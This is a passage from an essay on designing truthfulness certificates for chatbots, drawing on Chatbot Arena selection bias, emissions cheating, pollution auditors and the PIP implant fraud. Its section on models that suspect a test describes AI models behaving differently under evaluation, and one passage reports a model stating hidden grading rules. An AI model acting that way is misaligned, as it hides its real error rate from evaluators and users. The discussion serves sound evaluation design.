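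To see what luck alone could do, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is unremarkable, but a company that could hide the lower score would gain four places for nothing. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. (The paper's simulations are less helpful. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.)

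The site also gave some companies far more data to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies the paper criticises, which is a reason to read its account of the site's motives carefully. The advantage from picking the best score, however, follows from simple statistics.

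Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true false-statement rate of 4.2%. A test of 2,000 independent questions measures each rate with a standard uncertainty of 0.45 percentage points. The lowest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best result will be about

4.2% − 1.54 × 0.45% = 3.5%

The version that the developer picks looks about 0.7 points better than it is, although all ten are equally good.

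This calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing them on the same questions leaves less room for luck. If the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the average gain is

1.54 × 0.45 × √(1 − *ρ*)

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. It was 0.90 across all the questions in two benchmarks, but only 0.46 for the average of the two scores. The smaller benchmark caused most of the random variation in that average, and the models' results agreed less on it. The gain from ten versions would be about 0.2 points with a correlation of 0.90, and about 0.5 points with a correlation of 0.46.

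A certifier that doesn't know how many versions a developer tried can't correct for them. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a result stopped being convincing. A pass mark can be adjusted by the same reasoning, and allowing for 27 independent versions would lower the maximum number of false answers from 85 in 2,000 to 75. On another leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 claims that one model was better than the next lacked statistical support even before they allowed for hidden versions.

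Choosing between versions is a normal part of development, and sometimes one really is better. The bias arises because the developer reports the same result it used to choose the version. If the laboratory gives the chosen version 2,000 new questions, the expected result is 4.2% again. Developers can therefore practise as much as they like on their own questions, as long as the certifier uses different ones and counts every official attempt.

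### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes both texts about AI tests and exercises that resemble them. During tests, recent models often generate text stating that the situation may be a test.

This weakens the inference from test to use. Suppose a model suspects a test on 90% of the laboratory's questions but hardly ever in ordinary conversation. If it gives false answers to 3% of questions when it is suspicious and 8% when it isn't, the laboratory measures

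0.90 × 3% + 0.10 × 8% = 3.5%

while users get a rate close to 8%.

These rates are invented, and a model that mentions a test hasn't necessarily changed its answer. A model that suspects it is being tested still won't have facts it never learned, but the suspicion could affect whether it guesses or admits that it doesn't know, and whether it contradicts a user who is wrong. Both matter a great deal for truthfulness.

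If the model says in some answers that it suspects a test, the laboratory could compare those answers with the rest. But the two groups of questions would probably differ in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without saying so. Marking models down for voicing suspicion would be a mistake, because it would give developers a reason to train them not to voice it, and the laboratory would lose a useful warning.

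### Which defences work

Keeping the test questions secret protects against leaks only until the questions appear in the developer's records. The laboratory therefore has to use new questions for every test or run the model on computers that the developer can't inspect.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation runs developers' models on other organisations' private data in a closed environment. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) says that the programme started with three tests and results from one model, and aims eventually to have hundreds of tests. The current tests, it says, concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), variants in the human genome, and emergencies shown in public-safety images. None of them measures truthfulness, though NIST plans to add language tasks.

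NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, so a company can't hide its bad scores. But NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A truthfulness certificate would have to support that expectation, so its test questions would need to be representative as well as secret.

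Keeping test material secret can also fail. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task in which Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that were not in the instructions but were checked by the hidden grading program. While working on 63 tasks, the model stated apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because an automated judge identified the cases, but a certifier should assume that its questions will sometimes leak.

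Registration deals with selection. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. In a truthfulness scheme, the developer would register a version before its test, and the laboratory would test it once. A developer could get around this by changing the model slightly and registering it again, which amounts to retaking the test. A certifier that allowed ten independent attempts a year could keep the total risk of a wrong pass to about 5% by lowering the maximum number of false answers from 85 to 77. This stricter limit would be hard on honest developers who update their models often, so it might be better to let developers choose their number of attempts in advance.

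Buying access as an ordinary customer prevents the developer from preparing a special version for the laboratory. Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena had no such protection, so nothing guaranteed that the version it ranked was the one available to the public. But anonymous buying alone would not have caught Volkswagen. The West Virginia team got its cars from rental agencies and a private owner, and the Volkswagens still passed in the laboratory. The team also had to drive them on the road, as customers do. Similarly, even when sent from an anonymously bought account, 2,000 short questions with one right answer each don't look much like a customer's conversations.

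The strongest defence is to compare the test result with a sample of real use, because a developer can improve that sample only by giving users fewer false answers. The certifier should choose the conversations at random and first adjust for legitimate differences from the test, such as a different mix of subjects. It can then set a separate limit for real use, as Europe did for car emissions. If people check 1,000 real answers, the standard error near the 5% test limit is 0.69 percentage points. Allowing 1.645 times that error raises the limit for real use to 6.1%, which is 1.23 times the test limit, a ratio known as the conformity factor. With 4,000 answers, the limit falls to 5.6% and the factor to 1.11. At 15 minutes an answer, checking the larger sample takes 1,000 hours, which a major developer can afford but most small ones cannot.

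A model that passes the test but clearly exceeds the limit in use should lose its certificate, whatever the reason, and the certifier doesn't need to prove that anybody cheated. American regulators spent more than a year looking for the cause of Volkswagen's excess emissions, but the lack of an explanation was enough for them to threaten to withhold certification.

### Secret questions and the right to object

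Secrecy is unfair to a developer that fails because the answer key is wrong, since it can't check questions it isn't allowed to see. American regulators, by contrast, published the speed pattern for their emissions test, so any manufacturer could repeat the test and dispute the result, but Volkswagen could also write software to recognise the test. Europe's road test is a reasonable compromise because the rules are public but the exact drive isn't fixed in advance. The rules also protect manufacturers by forbidding extreme driving intended to make a car fail (or pass).

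A truthfulness scheme could likewise publish its method and keep the questions secret until the test is over. If the laboratory marked 84 answers false, it would show the developer those questions, the model's answers and the evidence against them. The developer could object before the decision became final, and an expert with no ties to either side would rule on each objection.

The laboratory would then need a completely new set of questions for that developer. Replacing only the 84 would leave 1,916 questions that the model had already answered without a recorded falsehood. If the model repeated those answers and made false statements on 4.2% of the replacements, it would make three or four in the whole test, a rate of about 0.2%. After retiring a set, the laboratory can publish all of it so that outsiders can check the answer key too.

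Appeals also introduce a bias. Developers will object when the laboratory wrongly marks an answer false, but they have no reason to report a false answer that it marked true. If the laboratory counted 84 false answers and made ten mistakes of each kind, successful appeals would reduce the count to 74, although the correct figure is still 84. The expert should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that the laboratory accepted, and the certifier should correct the result for the errors found there.

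## Whether certifiers report failures

Secret questions and samples of real conversations are useful only if someone announces bad results, so the seventh condition for an informative certificate is that the certifier reports failures and acts on them. It has a reason not to, because the company it judges normally chooses it, pays it and can switch to another certifier next year. If it revokes a chatbot's certificate, it loses the yearly fee and may worry its other clients. Unless someone repeats the test, it loses nothing by recording a failing 5.2% as a passing 4.9%.

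### Impartiality rules and their limits

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management system certifiers, identifies the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality. Neither it nor ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, forbids the fee. Both instead set requirements meant to limit the fee's influence.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. A certifier that advised a developer on reducing false answers would later judge its own advice. Employees who have advised a client must stay out of decisions about that product for a set period, often two years. The certifier must also identify risks to its impartiality and have a group with balanced interests, usually a committee, review how it handles them. If the certifier's managers ignore the group's advice, the group can take the matter to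 the accreditation body.

The accreditation body can suspend a certifier that breaks these rules, but it has a similar conflict of interest because it charges certifiers for its work. The European Union reduces this conflict by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which gives certifiers little chance to look for a more lenient one, and by barring that body from operating for profit.

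A developer that fails with one certifier can still apply to another, and under the confidentiality rules buyers will normally see only the pass. A certifier must tell an unsuccessful applicant why it failed, but it normally keeps the failure private. Its public directory shows valid certificates, and a revoked one may disappear from the list. EU law on medical devices largely prevents manufacturers from shopping around in this way. They may not apply to two certifiers for the same assessment at once, and they must declare any earlier refusal. A truthfulness scheme could go further and publish every application and its outcome, as NIST does in its evaluation programme.

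### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Measuring how much the fee distorts an auditor's judgement is usually hard, because nobody else has checked what the auditor should have found. Economists were able to measure it for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200–300), less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

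Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the regulator and the researchers changed the rules in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
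- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Careless measurement would have scattered the results on both sides of the limit, so the auditors must have been inventing many of their readings.

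Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average fall depends heavily on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1%, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

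The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who faces repeat measurements still benefits from a reputation for leniency if plants choose their auditors.

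In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved reforms based on the study, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt only some of these reforms. The rules provide for random selection and bar auditors with ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But they don't address the conflict of interest that comes from how auditors are paid, and they leave fees to government guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

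### Repeat checks on a truthfulness laboratory

Repeating a test is easier for a language model than for a chimney, because a stored version of the model stays the same between the two tests. Suppose a laboratory reports a false-statement rate of 4.5% for a model whose true rate is 6.5%. A second laboratory then asks the same version 2,000 new questions. If the first laboratory were honest, each result would have a standard uncertainty of about 0.46 percentage points, and the difference between them would have one of

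√2 × 0.46 = 0.66 points

The overseer could investigate whenever the second result is more than 1.1 points above the first. If the questions were independent and the grading perfect, it would wrongly suspect an honest laboratory about 5% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 95% of the time.

A laboratory that takes half a point off every result is harder to catch, because a single check detects it less than a fifth of the time. But over 16 checks the average gap has a standard uncertainty of 0.17 points, so a half-point gap would be clear. The overseer therefore has to keep a record for each laboratory as well as settle individual cases.

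It could also look for a cluster of results just below 5%, like the pattern the Gujarat auditors produced. Such a cluster wouldn't prove dishonesty, because developers might improve their models only until they just pass. Duflo and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that plants cut their emissions just enough to comply, and rejected it because the repeat readings showed no such cluster.

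### Thirteen visits to an implant factory

The repeat measurements in Gujarat were also unannounced. The best-known case of certification without unannounced checks is that of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made breast implants with a cheap gel of its own instead of the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier and a different company from TÜV AUSTRIA, had certified PIP under EU rules. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. It announced the visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence.

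The implants were rupturing unusually often, and in March 2010 the French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in an inspection. By then PIP had sold almost a million implants, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America.

TÜV Rheinland says in its defence that the rules required it to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and concealed everything about the other gel. French criminal courts accepted that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000, arguing that it could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

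Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that the law at the time gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's work is meant to protect patients, and that when patients could claim compensation was a matter for national law.

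National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had dealt with the question by then found it not liable. In May 2023, France's highest civil court confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, but overturned parts of the lower courts' decisions and sent those cases back to an appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's statement describes the overturned parts but leaves out the finding of fault. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the same court went further in 2024 and ruled that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for.

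The EU had already changed the rule for the future. Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device law. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples from production or from the market. These visits may be infrequent, but manufacturers can no longer be sure when they could cheat without being caught.

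A chatbot's certifier can ask it questions from an ordinary account on any day, which is equivalent to an unannounced visit. Responding to warning signs takes more organisation. The PIP implants were rupturing long before anybody opened one to look at the gel, and a chatbot's users will probably notice false answers before its certifier does. Most of them will complain to the developer, if they complain at all. A truthfulness scheme would have to give the certifier access to those complaints and set the number that requires a new test, because a certifier paid by the developer has little reason to look for failures.

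### A label for a petrol-powered alarm clock

PIP had to work hard to deceive its certifier. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, was much easier to get by deception because most products had no certifier. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, invented four companies and applied for labels for 20 fictitious products. It obtained labels for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" whose picture showed an electric heater with a feather duster attached.

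From 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency required manufacturers to have products tested by an accredited laboratory and certified by a body that the agency recognised. Certification bodies have to retest at least 10% of the models each year, many of them bought from shops or warehouses, and the agency publishes a list of the products it disqualifies. The reform stopped invented products from being certified, because they can't pass a laboratory test. But manufacturers pay the certifiers, who arrange the retests of products they approved themselves, so a certifier that reports a failure may be reporting its own mistake. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements were made by colleges that had never audited those plants, so they had less reason to hide a failure.

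### How much an audit of an AI company can detect

The fullest plan for applying these lessons to AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It concerns the safety and security of the companies that build the most advanced models, not truthfulness in particular, although it counts false medical information among the failures developers need to prevent. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote audits, so they stand to gain from demand for this work. The plan's four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

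| Level | Length of the audit | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
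| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of |

At the first audit level that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, roughly as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's documents. At the second, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

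A truthfulness certificate would need the second level's check on the model, but probably not the third level's years of access to the whole company. Outsiders need access to the company to judge how well it protects its model from theft, but they can find out how often a chatbot gives false answers by asking it questions. To hide a bad model from its customers, a developer would have to give them a better one. The certifier would need inside access mainly to get the random sample of real conversations.

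The paper's examples from other industries show how auditors lose their independence. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, so it was checking work it had helped to design. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. Boeing employees represented the regulator inside the company, and 39% of them reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17065 addresses Andersen's conflict, and an outside certifier removes Boeing's, but neither changes who pays for the certificate.

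AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard prohibits payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to lead to more work. The evaluator may also depend on the developer for early access to the next model, and a small research organisation could value that access more than the fee.

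### Compulsory audits

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These developers will no longer be able to avoid bad news by declining to have an audit. But a compulsory audit does little good if the auditor needs to please the company. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and under the old rules auditors still concealed most violations of the particle limit.

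The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of audits could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

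A truthfulness certificate could fail in the same way. If it covers only short factual questions, a developer could still cite it in court after a chatbot has agreed with a patient's mistaken idea about a drug. Some people have proposed laws that would protect audited developers from lawsuits, which would make a narrow audit even more valuable to them. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The certificate should therefore give its holder no protection for uses outside its scope.

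### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. They wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they would care mostly about falsehoods that could lead to claims, such as a wrong drug dose, and little about wrong answers on history. Business customers care about a wider range of errors, but each would prefer that another customer pay for a test whose results everyone can read. A regulator could run a fund to pay for tests, or an industry body could collect a levy from every developer. A 0.1% levy on a company with annual revenue of $500 million would raise $500,000, about the price of a first-level audit.

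For a truthfulness certificate, the most promising option seems to be a levy combined with random assignment among the laboratories accredited for the relevant scope. This is the closest option to what worked in Gujarat, and it doesn't require an insurer to care about history. A developer would still pay for its own test indirectly, through the levy, but it couldn't pay less or switch laboratories after a bad result. If joining the scheme were voluntary, a developer with a poor model could still leave, so the scheme would have to publish departures as well as failures.

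### Whether there are enough independent evaluators

Random assignment needs several evaluators to choose from, and AI may not have enough. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would be judging. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator could hardly keep each client below that threshold. On this view, strict independence rules would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

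This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model could help to build a biological weapon. It matters less for truthfulness, because besides statisticians and software engineers the laboratory needs pharmacists, lawyers and librarians, most of whom have never worked for an AI company. The few specialists who own shares in a developer or recently worked for one could do limited technical work under a lead evaluator with no such ties, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits in general.

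The Gujarat results also weaken the objection, because the reforms didn't depend on finding new auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firms that hid violations at plants under the old rules reported them at plants where they had a fixed fee and someone might repeat their measurements. AI evaluators have less settled methods than people who sample smoke, so they will make more honest mistakes. That is a reason for more repeat checks, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose their evaluators.

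With only three or four laboratories, a developer would be tested by the same one every few years and could reward a lenient evaluator with a job or early access to a model. The scheme would need to make evaluators wait before joining a developer they had tested, and to guarantee every laboratory access to models on equal terms.

### What lawsuits can add

A certifier that may have to compensate victims has a reason to be strict even when its client would prefer leniency. In February 2023, a French appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). One lawyer represents about 15,000 women, and if they all received that average, the total would be about €250 million.

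A large certifier might survive such a bill, but an evaluator with 50 employees would not. Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators would refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They suggest legal protection for evaluators that follow established good practice, as long as at least one of the developer and the auditor remains responsible.

Lawsuits are also slow. French courts were still ruling on the PIP implants 14 years after the regulator discovered the fraud. And most false answers do too little provable harm for anyone to sue, even if a chatbot gives thousands of them a day. A certifier should be liable for what it controls, such as skipping a required test, ignoring complaints or concealing a result, but not for every falsehood a certified model produces. The accreditation body could penalize ordinary leniency more quickly by publishing each laboratory's record in the repeat checks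 and withdrawing accreditation from those whose results are consistently too low.

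## What a certificate and its mark may claim

Most people who use a certified chatbot will never read the certificate. They will see a small mark on the screen and guess what it means. If they guess wrong, even a sound test does them little good. The eighth condition, that readers understand the claim, therefore applies to the mark as well as the certificate. Marks on household appliances give some idea of how people are likely to interpret one.

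### Who stands behind a mark

The CE mark on a toaster sold in Europe is normally the manufacturer's own declaration that the toaster meets EU law. Where the law requires an outside body to check production, that body's four-digit number follows the letters CE. The mark is mainly for market inspectors and customs officers. It can't help a shopper choose between two toasters, because every toaster on legal sale has one.

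UL marks, common in North America, represent the findings of a third party, UL Solutions. If a lamp is "UL Listed", the company has tested samples against safety requirements and makes follow-up inspections. Its narrower "Classified" mark is for products it has evaluated only for certain hazards or conditions of use. The wording beside the mark names them, for example fire resistance. A truthfulness mark would also need to state what was evaluated, because no laboratory can test a chatbot on everything.

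The EU's energy label gives a grade from A to G instead of a pass, along with the appliance's energy consumption. Manufacturers usually supply the figures, so a detailed label doesn't necessarily mean that an independent body has tested the appliance.

A truthfulness scheme could also award grades, which would give developers a reason to keep improving after meeting the 5% limit. Energy Star is a pass-or-fail label, and *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that manufacturers design many refrigerators to meet its requirement almost exactly. But grades need precise measurement. Even after people checked the flagged answers in the worked example, the result had a standard uncertainty of about 0.63 percentage points. If each grade covered one percentage point, a model with a true rate in the middle of its grade would get the wrong grade 43% of the time. With grades three points wide,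 this would happen less than 2% of the time, but there would be room for only a few grades.

### How people read marks

Houde's earlier study, *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2018), examined how Americans choose refrigerators. Some buyers relied heavily on the Energy Star label and paid little attention to the electricity costs it was meant to summarise, some did the opposite, and others responded to neither. If a chatbot carried a mark showing that it had passed a test, users might similarly ignore its published false-statement rate.

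Grades can also become less useful as products improve. When too many appliances reached grade A, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) asked German consumers to choose between televisions labelled with the original or the extended scale, and found that people gave less weight to efficiency with the extended scale. In 2021 the EU began returning to a plain A–G scale, with requirements so strict that almost no products earned an A at first. Language models improve much faster than appliances, so a truthfulness scheme would have to tighten its requirements often and date each grade.

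People also tend to assume that a document about a subject is a promise about it. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects about them confidential. A privacy policy only describes what the company does with the information, which may include selling it. Similarly, many people will probably assume that a certificate for AI management means the AI gives correct answers.

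### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit organisation that awarded privacy seals to websites. Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. He measured trustworthiness using independent data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or offered unwanted software. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites with no seal.

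Nearly 95% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were therefore fine, and SiteAdvisor did not measure quite what TRUSTe certified. The seal mainly covered a site's privacy practices and whether it followed its own policy, so a site could have the seal and still offer bad software. But few visitors would have known this, and those who trusted a site because of the seal would have done better to treat it as a warning.

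TRUSTe also failed to carry out some of its own checks. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The commission also alleged that TRUSTe let clients go on calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

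*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a certification programme can fail, and TRUSTe is an example of both. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the holder of a mark doesn't meet the criteria, which is a danger when nobody repeats the check. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets the criteria but they don't achieve the programme's purpose, as when a site follows a policy that protects nobody.

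Weak standards attract weak applicants because a seal is worth most to a company that customers would otherwise distrust. A well-known shop gains little from one. Suppose there are 1,000 AI developers, of which 800 have sound models and 200 have poor ones. If 20% of the sound developers apply for a seal and 60% of the poor ones do, there are 160 sound applicants and 120 poor ones. A certifier that passes everyone produces this result:

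poor models among those with the seal: 120 / 280 = 43%

poor models among those without it: 80 / 720 = 11%

Now suppose the certifier uses a test that passes 95% of sound applicants and 10% of poor ones. The seal goes to 152 sound models and 12 poor ones, so only 7% of the models with the seal are poor. If the test rejected fewer than 68% of the poor applicants, buyers would do better to choose a model without the seal.

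A strict test also changes who applies, because a developer that expects to fail has no reason to pay for it, particularly if the certifier publishes failures. Cihon and colleagues recommend that failure have serious consequences, so that the companies that take part try to meet the criteria. But they warn against making the assessment itself burdensome, since developers who could pass might then not apply.

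### What today's AI certificates cover

None of the main AI certificates and assessments now available or planned sets a general limit on false statements, so none should be called a truthfulness certificate. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme comes closest in method because it tests performance in a defined domain.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only a developer's management system. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that it doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put a management system mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could take as a claim about the product. A chatbot's opening screen serves much the same purpose as packaging, so an ISO/IEC 42001 mark there would break the rule.

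The AI Act will require conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission, who does the assessment depends on the kind of system. The Act calls an outside assessor a notified body.

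| Kind of system | Rules apply from | Who assesses it | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | 4 years |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and exams | 2 December 2027 | The provider | No outside certificate |
| AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the law on that product requires | 5 years |

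A general chatbot isn't in the table because it isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of these uses. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not yet requested standards for them, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

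The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI systems. They have since published one, EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for AI providers' quality management systems, so the only finished standard is another one about how an organisation works. Outsiders also have trouble following how the committees reach their decisions, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman announced a request for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

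A provider assessing its own system under the EU AI Act checks its quality management system, technical documentation and design process, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. Autischer and colleagues tried self-certification on software that recognises emotions in faces, using a German catalogue of criteria instead of the Act's procedure. When they tested the software, they found problems with its performance and documentation that had not come up in the first assessment. They had time to assess only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, so a mark that gave only the catalogue's name would not show that the other four had been left out.

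Notified bodies look at more than paperwork. BSI, the British company, expects AI Act assessments to focus on matters such as the testing and validation of datasets, data governance and bias. The Act requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use, but sets no figure. A notified body's authorisation is also broad. A single code in the 2026 regulation covers all generative AI, whereas UKAS's schedule for BSI's laboratories lists individual clauses of product standards.

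The rules for ending a certificate are better developed. The European Commission's *Article 44* requires a notified body to restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. A truthfulness scheme could copy all of these rules, but a validity period of four or five years would be far too long for a chatbot.

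### Tests for applications

BSI has also begun testing language models directly. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported the launch in October. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes technical testing of a model that a customer has adapted for its own purposes, against "defined, measurable criteria" and in realistic uses. Testing an adapted model is sensible because a laboratory can base its questions on the model's purpose. But BSI advertises the service as a way to prove that the model "can be trusted", which is a much larger claim than saying it met certain criteria. The description mentions accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability, but not truthfulness or a limit on false answers. A customer that advertises its result should publish the criteria too.

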